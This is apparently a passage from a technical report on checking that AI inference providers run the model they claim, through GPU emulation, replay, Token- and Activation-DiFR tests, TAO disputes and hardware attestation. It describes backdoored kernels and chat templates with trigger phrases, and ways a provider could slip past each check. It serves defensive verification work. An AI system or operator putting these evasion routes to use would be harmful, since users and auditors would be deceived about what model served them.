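The emulator first has to reproduce the arithmetic of the tensor cores, the parts of the GPU that multiply matrices. A tensor core takes a group of products, lines them up with the largest one, cuts off any digits past a fixed position and adds what remains. The size of the group affects the result. Suppose a chip keeps three digits, counted from the largest number in the group, and adds 100, −100, 0.6 and 0.6. If it adds all four together, it cuts each 0.6 to 0 and the total is 0. If it adds two at a time, the large numbers cancel first and the total is 1.2.

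Real GPUs differ in the same way. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) fed carefully chosen numbers to the chips and found that the A100 adds eight products at a time to its running total, while the H100 adds sixteen. NVIDIA doesn't document this behaviour. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) used similar experiments to describe eleven GPUs, and Cankaya based the emulator's settings on that research.

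The next step is to reproduce the special functions, such as exponentials and reciprocals. GPUs approximate these with dedicated circuits, and NVIDIA publishes limits on the error but not the exact outputs. Cankaya ran every possible 32-bit input through GPUs and stored the results in tables. The table for powers of two is 4 gigabytes. Xie and Su (2026) later worked out the circuits' arithmetic in *SFU-Sim*, so a program can calculate the outputs without a table. Their results matched the hardware on every input for three generations of NVIDIA GPU, not including the H100's.

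The emulator also has to add in the same order as each kernel. In Qwen3-4B, which Cankaya emulated, a typical sum has 2,560 products. An A100 tensor core handles 16 per instruction, so a kernel that works through the sum from start to finish needs 160 instructions in a row. Each instruction starts from the running total from the previous one, and that total affects where the tensor core cuts off digits, so a different order could change the result.

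Attention needs extra care. The kernel that Cankaya copied, FlashAttention-2, reads earlier tokens in blocks and keeps a running sum of exponentials. To stop the numbers from getting too large, it measures each score s against the highest score so far, m. When a new block contains a higher score, the kernel rescales the old sum:

new sum = old sum · 2^(old m − new m) + Σ 2^(s − new m)

If the highest score rises from 3 to 5, for example, the kernel multiplies the old sum by a quarter. NVIDIA's compiler fuses this multiplication with the next addition, so the emulator has to do the same. It also has to use the GPU's versions of sine and cosine, which differ slightly from a CPU's, and round to BF16 wherever the GPU does.

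Finally, emulation requires knowing which kernel the GPU used. Cankaya began with CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open-source kernel library. Most software uses cuBLAS, which is closed-source and selects a kernel based on the matrices' shapes. Cankaya found no obvious pattern in the selection, but a cuBLAS interface reports which kernel it would use for a given shape. The emulator's catalogue records the kernel for each shape and GPU model, and matches each kernel to one of four orders of addition. A catalogue of hundreds of thousands of shapes takes up only a few megabytes.

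### How well the emulator matched

On an A100, the emulator reproduced the attention calculation for a 4,000-token text with no differences across 71 million numbers, including intermediate results and the final output. It also reproduced the feed-forward block, the other main part of each layer, on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. A complete pass through all 36 layers on the A100 also matched.

Replaying inference with the wrong kernel prevents a bit-for-bit match. On an L40 with 256 tokens, 71% of the outputs of one matrix multiplication differed between CUTLASS and cuBLAS, typically in the last digit or two.

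The remaining errors on the H100 occurred with short texts, for which cuBLAS sometimes uses a family of closed kernels called nvjet. Cankaya had not worked out the order in which these kernels add numbers. At 100 tokens, 37.9% of the numbers in one matrix multiplication were wrong. The errors had disappeared by 250 tokens, but many everyday questions are shorter than that.

The published comparisons all cover forward passes that process a whole text at once. When a server generates an answer, it processes one new token per request at each step, so its matrices are much smaller and it may use different kernels. A verifier would have to catalogue and test those kernels too.

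The emulator also can't yet run mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. Most leading models work this way. Cankaya read the code for one such Qwen model and found no arithmetic the emulator lacks, but has not built the extension. Several mixture-of-experts models gave identical results in the repeatability tests. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) covers matrix multiplication on AMD's chips from the MI100 to the MI300X, but nobody has yet added the kernels and special functions needed for a full model.

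A provider willing to change its kernels can make some of this work unnecessary. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* describes kernels that avoid tensor cores and use only operations whose rounding follows an international standard. The kernels gave identical bits on the A100, L40S and H100 in tests of the matrix multiplications that involve weights, but they don't cover attention.

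### A second implementation

Two ordinary inference programs don't meet the conditions of Wheeler's test, because they can add numbers in different orders. Running the model on another company's chips would add diversity, but the results would still differ even without tampering. The emulator follows the first system's order of addition and rounding, so the verifier can require every bit to match. *EigenAI* (2026), a system for settling disputes about inference, also depends on identical results.

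The emulator doesn't run the server's GPU code. Suppose someone alters a GPU kernel to change the logits whenever a certain phrase appears, but the provider declares the original kernel. The emulator lacks the alteration, so its replay of any request containing the phrase won't match.

The emulator is still less independent than Wheeler's second compiler. GCC's developers wrote that compiler from the definition of C, without copying tcc's output. Cankaya had no complete definition of GPU arithmetic and corrected the emulator until it agreed with real GPUs. Its special-function tables are recordings of GPU output, and its kernel catalogue comes from cuBLAS. If those chips or libraries had a fault that affected ordinary inputs, the emulator has it too. A match shows that the server behaved like the GPUs Cankaya measured.

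Using emulators written by other people would make a shared fault less likely. Badash and colleagues wrote their own tensor core emulator, which matched real GPUs on all 100,000 random matrix multiplications they tried. They have not yet built it into a complete model.

Wheeler also had to assume that the tester's computer doesn't falsify the result. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya suggests withholding the provider's claimed output from the machine that replays the inference, so that a compromised machine can't simply copy it. A small trusted device would compare the two outputs.

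### Spot-checking served requests

A verifier can't replay everything a large provider serves, so Cankaya proposes checking a random sample. The provider records each request and immediately gives the verifier a hash of the record. The verifier later chooses records to check, and the provider has to produce data that matches their hashes. Because the hashes come first, the provider can't correct a false record after learning that the verifier has picked it. Devices on the network cables hash all the traffic, which makes it harder to leave a request out. The replay happens inside the provider's building, so users' conversations don't leave it.

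The provider can hash one late result, such as the last layer's output for the last token, instead of storing every number the model calculates. That result depends on nearly all the earlier calculations.

If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If 0.1% of records are false, checking 3,200 at random has a 1 − 0.999^3,200, or 0.96, probability of catching at least one. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the provider. Cankaya estimates that for a model using 100 billion weights per token, replaying 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens would keep about three fast server processors busy for a day. Emulating the original hardware would raise this at least tenfold, to 30 or more processors.

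The formula assumes that the checks are independent, but in Cankaya's estimate the 3,200 requests come from 50 batches of 64. If a provider falsified whole batches, the verifier would in effect have made only 50 checks, and at the same 0.1% rate, its chance of finding a false batch would be about 5%.

Random checks also provide very little evidence about any one answer. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, handles about 2 trillion tokens a day, or roughly 333 million requests at 6,000 tokens each.

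| False answers per day | Chance that 3,200 checks find one |
|---|---|
| 333,000 (0.1%) | 96% |
| 33,300 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.001% |

An attacker who wants to put a flaw into one company's code may need to alter only one answer. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the verifier would have to replay 95% of all requests. Random checks are much better at catching a provider that uses a cheaper model for a noticeable share of its traffic. A user worried about one answer would do better to ask the verifier to replay that one, if the provider still has the record.

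A check can fail even if the provider hasn't cheated. Cankaya points out that a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory and the checking software can have bugs. Both sides therefore need to measure how often false alarms occur and agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch.

### Changes that an exact replay misses

If the provider declares a kernel that contains a backdoor, the verifier will copy the backdoor too, and the replay will match. Someone still has to read the kernel's source code, as with Wheeler's compilers, and outsiders can't do that for a closed library such as cuBLAS. An exact replay also reproduces the rounding that activates the compiler backdoors built by Chen and colleagues, so it would produce the attacker's answer again.

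Replay can't detect changes that don't affect the computed values. Cankaya got identical results whether a model's layers were all on one GPU or divided among two or four, so a provider could misreport the number of GPUs and still pass a replay. A server could also pass while secretly copying users' conversations to someone else.

Batch-invariant kernels also hide the batch size, which removes evidence of undeclared work. Suppose a provider reports a batch of eight requests but secretly adds a ninth. With ordinary kernels, the extra request can change the rounding of the other eight, and if it does, an exact replay with a batch of eight would fail. With batch-invariant kernels, the replay would match. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require providers to use kernels that are not batch-invariant, to keep the batch size checkable. A provider could still hide extra requests while a server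 reads prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, because batch size had no observed effect there in the tests.

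## Checking outputs within a numerical tolerance

Exact replay needs a complete record of the hardware, kernels and batch sizes behind an answer, and a provider that runs one model on several types of GPU may not keep one. A verifier can still repeat the request, but then has to judge whether any differences are small enough to be rounding. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe two ways to do this. Token-DiFR compares the provider's tokens with the ones a trusted copy of the model would have chosen. Activation-DiFR compares numbers from inside the model. (The name stands for "divergence from reference".)

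### Sampling with a shared seed

At temperatures above zero, an honest server chooses tokens at random, so many different answers are legitimate. Token-DiFR removes most of this freedom by fixing the random numbers. It is designed around Gumbel-Max sampling, which vLLM and most other modern servers use. After applying any top-k and top-p filters, the sampler calculates a total for each remaining token i,

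s_i = z_i + T · g_i

and picks the token with the highest total. Here z_i is the token's logit, T is the temperature, and g_i is random noise, which a computer can make by drawing a number u between 0 and 1 and calculating −ln(−ln u). Over many draws, this picks each token exactly as often as ordinary sampling would.

A seed determines the sampling noise, so if the provider and verifier share the seed, their tokens can differ only when their logits differ.

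As in the quickest form of exact replay, the verifier feeds the provider's answer to its own copy of the model instead of generating a new one. Both sides therefore work from the same earlier tokens, and one disagreement doesn't cause others. The score for each token that the provider claims is

score = s(verifier's choice) − s(claimed token)

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the temperature is 1:

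| Token | Logit | Noise | Total | Probability without the seed | Score if claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 5.00 | 0.20 | 5.20 | 84% | 0 |
| Lyon | 3.00 | 2.15 | 5.15 | 11% | 0.05 |
| Nice | 2.00 | −0.40 | 1.60 | 4% | 3.60 |

The verifier would choose "Paris". If the provider claims "Lyon", the score of 0.05 could easily be due to rounding, since BF16 numbers between 4 and 8 are about 0.03 apart. "Nice" would require an error of 3.6. A verifier without the seed would have to accept "Nice", because an honest server would choose it about once in 24 tries.

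If the verifier's filters exclude the claimed token altogether, its score is infinite, so the verifier caps all scores at some maximum.

Both sides also have to draw random numbers at the same rate. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives the example of Ollama, which doesn't draw a random number when top-p leaves only one token. If the verifier's program draws one anyway, all its later noise will fail to match Ollama's. vLLM doesn't have this problem.

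The user should choose the seed, or the provider should commit to it before seeing the request. Otherwise the provider could generate 1,000 answers with different seeds and send the one it liked best, and the check would find no discrepancy in any token.

### Calibrating on honest servers

A single token's score is usually weak evidence, so the verifier averages the scores of many tokens. The verifier first calibrates the test by running the declared model on every setup it would accept, to find out how high the average can get on an honest server.

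Karvonen and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Their reference setup was vLLM on one H200 GPU, in BF16 at temperature 1. The other honest setups used A100s, four GPUs instead of one, or Hugging Face's Transformers instead of vLLM. They then configured servers with one wrong setting each and collected hundreds of thousands of tokens from every setup. They used half the tokens to set up each test and the other half to evaluate it.

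They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen batch of tokens from a faulty server scores higher than one from an honest server. A value of 0.5 means the test does no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They also reported a stricter version that considers only tests with a false-alarm rate below 1%.

The paper's headline result is that over 98% of tokens match between an honest provider and the verifier. About 99% matched for the two smaller models, but the rate for Qwen3-30B-A3B ranged from 95% with Transformers to almost 100% on an identical H200 setup.

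Faulty servers also match most of the time. Models with 4-bit weights still chose the same token as the verifier in 92% to 93% of cases. Even servers using the wrong seed matched 76% to 85% of the time, because the model is often so sure of the next token that the noise makes no difference. That is why the test needs so many tokens. The table gives the strict AUC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, with the honest vLLM setups pooled:

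| Tokens | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit KV cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

The paper reports that Token-DiFR detects 4-bit quantization with an ordinary AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. A verifier who can't tolerate many false alarms should rely on the stricter AUC, which is 0.977, and plan on about 1,000 tokens.

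The test never detected the temperature change, however many tokens it used, because the H200 server with the wrong temperature agreed with the H200 verifier on more tokens (99%) than an honest A100 server did (97%). When the researchers accepted only the H200 setup, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

A simpler measure, cross-entropy, did detect the wrong temperature in the pooled setting. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the verifier's model gives each claimed token, and it needs no seed. Higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more common, which raises the average. But a dishonest provider can adjust the average. Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature of a 4-bit Llama model until its cross-entropy matched the original's, which made the measure almost useless for detecting the substitution. Token-DiFR still detected it, so running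 both tests makes sense.

### Fingerprints of a model's activations

When two servers choose the same token, that token gives Token-DiFR no evidence, even if one server uses quantized weights. The activations (the numbers that pass through the model's layers) still differ, so Activation-DiFR compares those.

A model has thousands of activations per token, too many to send with every answer. The provider therefore multiplies them by a random matrix to get a fingerprint of, say, eight numbers. The verifier makes the same matrix from a shared seed, runs the text through its own copy of the model, and measures the distance between the two fingerprints:

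d = √(Σ_i (f_i − f′_i)²)

Each number in a fingerprint is a weighted sum of all the activations, so a change in any activation tends to change the fingerprint. This kind of compression roughly preserves distances, so a large difference in the activations usually gives a large d.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC of 0.9997. The strict AUC was 0.985 with two tokens and 1.000 with four. Detecting an 8-bit KV cache took about 16 tokens. The strict AUC for a wrong seed or temperature stayed at about 0.51 because the fingerprint doesn't cover the sampler.

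An earlier method, TOPLOC, takes the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer and their positions, and encodes them as a polynomial. For Llama-3.1-8B, this takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full set of activations. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method detected changes to the model, prompt or precision with 100% accuracy and no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues write that its threshold, which is the same for every model, fails to detect small changes such as quantization.

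Both statements can be true because they concern different changes. Ong and colleagues used FP32 and BF16 in their precision tests. They acknowledge that the margin for detecting FP8, an 8-bit format, is small, and they did not test compressed KV caches. Karvonen and colleagues studied moves to 8 or 4 bits, which would save money for a host already serving a model in BF16. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, tried TOPLOC on three cost-cutting attacks, one of which passed off 4-bit weights as 16-bit. Its detection rate ranged from 62% to 97%, depending on the attack.

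The fixed threshold seems to be more of a problem than the fingerprint. When Karvonen and colleagues fitted a separate threshold to each case, TOPLOC's fingerprints also revealed 4-bit weights within a few tokens. Activation-DiFR did the same with less data. It needed 0.31 bytes per token to detect an 8-bit KV cache in Llama with a strict AUC of 0.999, while TOPLOC needed 0.63.

Using different GPUs on the two sides increased the data needed per token much more than the choice of method did. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Activation-DiFR needed 0.28 bytes per token when both sides used H200s and 7.25 bytes, about 26 times as much, when the provider used A100s.

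### Text that the model never wrote

A matching fingerprint shows that the declared model produces those activations when it reads the text, but not that the model wrote the text. A provider could write an answer by hand, run the prompt and answer through the audited weights, and send the resulting fingerprint. The verifier would repeat the calculation and find a match.

Ong and colleagues acknowledge that text from a cheaper model can pass in this way. Karvonen and colleagues reply that a provider would still have to run the correct model to make the fingerprints, and so would not avoid the cost. That is only partly reassuring, because a provider might still save something. A GPU can read a finished text several times faster than it can generate one, since it processes many tokens at once. The cost argument also doesn't apply to somebody who wants to insert insecure code into an answer,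 because their aim isn't to save money.

Token-DiFR closes most of this gap. When the seed is fixed, the provider has to claim almost exactly the tokens that the verifier would have sampled, and a handwritten answer would soon produce large scores. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using the two methods together when the stakes are high.

### Limits for each operation

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) sets two kinds of tolerance limit for each operator, a single step of the calculation such as a matrix multiplication. The system is meant for models whose weights are available to everyone who might have to check a result.

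The first comes from the mathematics of rounding. If a computer adds n numbers x_i one after another, the error in the total is at most

γ · Σ |x_i|, where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

and u is the largest relative error from rounding once, about 0.00000006 in FP32. For 4,097 numbers whose absolute values add up to 100, the limit is about 0.024. Rounding errors rarely all push in the same direction, though. If they are independent and average out to zero, the error is very unlikely to exceed about 4u√(n − 1) · Σ |x_i|, which is 0.0015 here.

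The second kind of limit comes from measurement. Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs through each model on four types of GPU and recorded how much each operator's output differed between them. They multiplied the largest differences by three as a safety margin. For language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

A dispute works as follows:

1. The model's owner publishes hashes of the weights and of the list of operators, along with the measured limits.
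2. The provider runs a request and publishes a hash of the result. If nobody objects within a set time, the result stands.
3. A challenger who repeats the run and finds too large a difference can open a dispute. The provider divides the calculation into parts and commits to the inputs and outputs of each.
4. The challenger picks the first part whose output is outside the limits. They divide that part again, and continue until one operator is left.
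5. The two sides now agree on the operator's inputs. If its output breaks the theoretical limit, the provider loses. If not, a committee repeats the operation and votes on whether the output is within the measured limits.

With two parts per round, a dispute over Qwen3-8B took 13 steps. The challenger did between 0.46 and 1.00 times the computation needed to run the model once. Across all four models tested, the range was 0.39 to 1.24 times.

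Yao and colleagues also report that the system slows Qwen3-8B by only 0.3%. That figure covers turning on the software's deterministic settings, but not the time the challenger takes to repeat the run. All the tests used FP32, so a host that normally uses BF16 would have to switch to FP32, which would slow it far more, or recalibrate the system for BF16.

The researchers tested the limits by trying to adjust the numbers inside Qwen3-8B so that it chose a different next token while every operator stayed within its limit. This worked in up to 12.6% of attempts under the worst-case theoretical limits and up to 2.4% under the tighter ones. It never worked under the measured limits, and 1,000 honest runs caused no disputes.

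The zero success rate is less reassuring than it looks because the target tokens were chosen from the whole vocabulary, and their logits were typically about 18 to 26 below the leader's. Even with the measured limits at their tightest, the failed attacks closed this gap by about 0.8 on average. If the leading token has a probability of 60% and the runner-up 30%, their logits differ by only 0.7, so an attacker willing to accept the runner-up might succeed. Yao and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on a tie-break rule for nearly tied tokens, which would reduce the provider's choice between them.

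Checking operators one at a time would probably also miss a backdoor like the one Chen and colleagues built, in which the model magnifies a normal rounding difference. The final answers would differ, but each operator's output would be within its limit for the inputs it received, so the dispute would end with no fault found. Testing the final tokens could catch a text-generating version of this attack if the verifier ran the uncompiled model.

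### Every accepted setup widens the tolerance

Calibration has to cover the least similar pair of honest setups. The results for Qwen3-30B-A3B show how much each addition costs:

| Setups accepted as honest | 4-bit weights | 8-bit KV cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM on one H200 | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| vLLM on H200s and A100s | Detected | Detected | Missed |
| The same, plus Transformers | Detected | Hard to detect | Missed |

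Karvonen and colleagues left the Transformers library out of their main results because the differences between its honest outputs and vLLM's were about as large as those caused by an 8-bit KV cache. Liu and Tsai found a similar problem with quantized files, where each additional build environment gives an attacker more room to hide changes. In TAO, a new GPU or library version can cause disputes between honest parties until someone measures its error and raises the limits.

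Somebody therefore has to decide what counts as an acceptable difference. The tests in *IMMACULATE* treat BF16 as honest and FP8 as an attack. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a verifier could use the effect of an 8-bit KV cache as a convenient measure of how much noise to allow. The same deployment could pass one of these tests and fail the other.

If a provider declares which setup handled each request, the verifier can use the limits for that setup alone. More detailed declarations allow narrower limits, and the full record that Cankaya asks for allows a tolerance of zero.

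### Rare changes and averaged scores

Averaging token scores works well for detecting a fault that affects every answer, but it can easily miss one that affects a single word. Suppose answers from the audited weights have an average score of 0.01, an average of 0.02 triggers the alarm, and each token's score is capped at 5. Changing one token in a 1,000-token answer then raises the average by at most 0.005, to about 0.015. This doesn't trigger the alarm, even if the change turns "allow" into "deny".

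The verifier can't raise an alarm for every high score. For Llama, about one token in 2,000 from the honest servers fell outside the verifier's top-k and top-p filters and so received the maximum score. If these tokens are spread evenly, roughly a third of honest 1,000-token answers contain at least one. The verifier could examine them individually, since a token from an honest server should fall only just outside the filters, but the published tests don't include this check.

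Other ways of combining the scores can help if the fault recurs. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that made the sampler choose evenly between the top two tokens 1% of the time. Averaging the scores did not reveal the bug in Qwen3-30B-A3B. When they kept only the highest scores (about one in 10,000) and set the rest to zero, they detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens, in which it occurred about 100 times. Nobody has shown that these methods can catch a change that an attacker makes only once.

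*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a cryptographic proof system that accepts an answer if the share of bad tokens is below a public threshold. At the default threshold, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song chose this default to catch wholesale cheating, such as using a cheaper model for an entire answer. A stricter threshold makes the proofs slower to produce.

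### From the user's text to the delivered text

All these tests compare what happens between the token IDs that enter the model and the activations or token IDs that come out. In the earlier formula,

answer = D(M(E(C(c))))

they check M. If the verifier takes the token IDs from the provider's records, the template C, encoder E and decoder D go unchecked.

Fogel and colleagues added a hidden instruction to a template, telling the model to give wrong answers when a user writes "please answer precisely". The provider's record of the prompt contains the instruction's tokens, so a verifier who replays the record gives its own model the same instruction, gets the same wrong answer, and finds a score close to zero. An encoder that turns "deny" into "allow" would also pass this check.

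If the verifier starts from the user's own text and applies the declared template and tokenizer, its prompt lacks the hidden instruction. The wrong answer is very unlikely given that prompt, so its tokens get high scores. The verifier doesn't need to know the trigger, because the request it replays contains it.

Checking outputs can reveal changes to the prompt. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B, using temperature zero, where the noise term disappears and no seed is needed. Groq's scores were close to those of an honest BF16 server, and Silicon Flow's fitted the FP8 format it advertised. Scores from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. Replaying those companies' own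 token IDs would have hidden the change in template and system prompt.

In the same audit, the researchers could not tell from a high score whether the template, the tokenizer or the weights had caused it, so they had to look at the answers. A dishonest provider could also pass the audit by running the correct model only for requests at temperature zero, which few ordinary users send.

The other end of the chain needs a check too, because an edit like Divyanshu's to Phi-4's vocabulary changes the delivered text but not the token IDs. A complete replay therefore has four steps:

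1. Get the conversation from the user, or check the provider's copy against a hash that the user kept.
2. Apply the declared template, system prompt and tokenizer to produce the prompt's token IDs.
3. Run the prompt and the provider's output IDs through the audited weights, and score the output.
4. Decode the output IDs with the developer's vocabulary, apply the declared stop strings, and compare the result with the text that the user received.

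Only the third step needs a tolerance. In the others, the verifier can require an exact match.

In the fourth step, the verifier has to decode the provider's IDs rather than re-encode the delivered text, because different IDs can produce the same text. For example, a model might write "://" as one token or two. The verifier can still detect a provider that alters the text, because the real IDs won't decode to what the user received, and IDs that match the altered text will get high scores in the third step. However, a very small alteration could fall within the tolerance.

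A verifier needs the weights, the full conversation and the seed to run these tests. As Song points out, customers don't have the weights if the company keeps them secret. The company can run the tests on its own servers or give an outside auditor access, but its customers then have to trust whoever ran them.

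## Attested hardware and cryptographic proofs

Replays and tolerance tests require the verifier to have the weights, and they cover only the requests the verifier repeats. A provider can avoid both limits by supplying its own evidence. It can run the model on hardware that signs a statement about the software it loaded (attestation), or it can prove mathematically that it carried out the declared calculation.

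### What the processor signs

Tinfoil, a company that sells access to language models, runs each one in a secure enclave. Its enclaves are virtual machines whose memory the processor encrypts so that the computer's operator can't read or alter it. As Tinfoil explains in *How verification works in Tinfoil*, Intel or AMD builds secret key material into the processor. When an enclave starts, the processor hashes the firmware, the kernel (the core of the operating system) and the start-up settings. The processor signs these hashes, called the enclave's measurements, with a key that the operator can't reach. The signed statement is called an attestation report.

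The report describes the enclave only as it was at start-up. The server reads the model's weights from disk later, so an ordinary report doesn't cover them. In *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running*, Tinfoil (2026) describes Modelwrap, a tool that extends the report to the weights:

1. Modelwrap downloads a specific version of a model, checks the files against Hugging Face's checksums, and packs them into a read-only disk image with a standard layout.
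2. It splits the image into blocks of 4 kilobytes, hashes each block and combines the hashes in a tree. The 32-byte hash at the top, the root hash, changes if any bit of the image changes.
3. Tinfoil puts the root hash in a public configuration file that also lists the versions of the server software. The hash of this file is one of the start-up settings that the processor measures.
4. When vLLM reads the weights, a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity checks every block against the root hash. If a block doesn't match, the read fails.
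5. The customer's software checks the signature on the report and compares the measurements with the ones in a public log. If they match, it encrypts the request with a key from the report, so that only the verified enclave can read it.

The report therefore shows that the enclave started with a particular root hash and with code that rejects any weights that don't match it. The image also holds the model's configuration files, so editing a tokenizer or chat template in the same folder would change the root hash.

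Tinfoil promises a check on each request in its article, but according to its documentation, the customer's software verifies an enclave once per connection. That enclave is a router that passes requests on to the models. According to Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure*, the router verifies the model enclaves itself and repeats the check periodically. For every request it forwards, the router accepts only the encryption key from the verified report.

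The router's code fixes which public repository belongs to each model, so Tinfoil can't change the repository without changing the router's measurement. But the router accepts the latest release from that repository, so Tinfoil could publish a release with different weights without changing the router's measurement, and the customer's check would still pass. The new release would appear in the public log, and the router publishes a list of the releases it currently accepts. A customer who wants a particular set of audited weights has to consult that list and compare root hashes.

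Evaluators could make this easier by running Modelwrap on the files they audit and publishing the root hash with their findings. In Tinfoil's tests, building the image for the 554-gigabyte Kimi K2 took 13 minutes and 25 seconds. Tinfoil points out that the same method lets customers confirm they are getting the same private model every time without seeing its weights. If an auditor with access to those weights has computed the root hash, customers can also confirm that the model is the audited one.

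The checks on disk reads made loading a model take about 80% longer, but the checks stop once the weights are in the GPU's memory. The enclave also slows the server. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran an 8-billion-weight Llama model on one H100 with and without the enclave. With a single request, speed fell from 117 to 99 tokens per second. With 64 requests at once, which is closer to commercial use, it fell from 971 to 943, a drop of 2.9%.

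### Why rounding stops mattering

Attestation doesn't require honest servers to produce identical answers, because it never compares outputs. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several commercial services with greedy decoding, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models. An attested server can use the fastest kernels, any batch size and even atomic additions without weakening the evidence.

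The evidence also covers every request sent to the verified enclave. Unlike a replay, it can expose a backdoored template without a request that contains the trigger, because editing the template changes a hash before any request is sent.

An attestation report doesn't show whether the software works properly. A server running the compiler bug behind Claude's missing tokens would still have produced valid signatures. Software can also change the weights after dm-verity has checked them, for example through vLLM's development command for updating a running model. Somebody has to read the measured configuration and confirm that such features are off.

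### From a measurement to source code

A measurement is only a hash, so it doesn't show what a program does. According to slides from FOSDEM (2024), a conference for open-source developers, any software vendor whose code runs in the enclave can supply a malicious program along with its correct hash unless builds are reproducible. The client can confirm that the program is authentic but can't tell what it does.

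Tinfoil has GitHub's servers build its enclave image and publish the expected measurements in Sigstore's public log. Tinfoil acknowledges in its documentation that the log proves which program the servers built but not, by itself, that the program matches the published source. Tinfoil therefore makes the image reproducible byte for byte, so an auditor can rebuild it and compare measurements, as Debian's rebuilders do with packages. Customers can rely on the log for everyday connections.

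For software that is hard to build reproducibly, *Attestable builds* (2025) proposes running the compiler inside an enclave, which then signs a statement that a given program came from a given version of the source. Developers don't have to rework their build process, but anyone relying on the statement must trust the enclave's hardware, whereas anyone can check a reproducible build on their own computer.

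Neither method lets outsiders check closed-source software against its source code. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* lists the libraries that programs use to control the GPU as part of a measured image, and notes that changing the drivers or the inference server changes the measurements. A host therefore can't secretly replace a library such as cuBLAS with its own version. But cuBLAS is closed-source, so an auditor who rebuilds the image has to copy in NVIDIA's compiled file. Only NVIDIA can compare that file with the source code, although the hash shows that everyone has the same file.

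The GPU signs its own report, and Tinfoil's enclaves don't start if that report fails verification. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the report covers the GPU's firmware and permanent settings. It doesn't cover the driver that the operating system uses to communicate with the GPU, so the processor's measurements have to include the driver.

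Outsiders can't rebuild the GPU's firmware either. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports that detailed specifications are scarce, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) still describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Tinfoil's statement that all the code running inside its enclaves is open source can't be true of NVIDIA's own libraries.

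### Apple's published images

Apple uses a similar check for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for a user's device. According to Apple's announcement, quoted on the forum of the German technology site ComputerBase, the device encrypts a request only to servers whose measurements match a software release in a public log.

In October 2024, Apple released the software images, the source code of some key components, and a virtual research environment that lets anyone run the software on a Mac. Researchers can disassemble the images and observe how the software behaves. They can't rebuild a component from source and compare the result, as they can with Tinfoil's image, if Apple hasn't published that component's source code. Apple also designs the servers' chips, so a user who wants to check Apple has to rely on attestation from Apple's own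 hardware.

### Who has to be trusted

Cai and colleagues describe attestation as moving trust from the provider to the hardware manufacturer. In practice, a customer who accepts an attestation report assumes that:

- the manufacturer has kept its signing keys secret
- the processor and GPU measure software correctly and keep the operator out
- the closed firmware and libraries contain no backdoor
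- somebody has read the open code and rebuilt it
- nobody has extracted a key from the machine

Tinfoil's documentation says that extracting the keys is "assumed impossible". In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that contradicts this assumption. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, someone with physical access to a server could obtain secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, including attestation keys that could also be used to undermine NVIDIA's GPU attestation. A provider with such a key could sign a report about an enclave that doesn't exist and run whatever it liked without enclave protection.

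AMD replied in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for its products. Intel replied in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research does not change its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope.

That position makes sense for a bank that rents servers from a cloud company and trusts that company's physical security. It is much less reassuring here, because the provider is the party under suspicion and may keep the machines in its own building. A verifier could ask for the servers to be housed in someone else's data centre, or for occasional replays, which a forged report would not help the provider pass.

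Many providers can't use this kind of attestation yet. *IMMACULATE* points out that only certain NVIDIA GPUs support it, and that adopting it widely would mean redesigning systems built on other chips, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Inferentia.

### Proving a calculation

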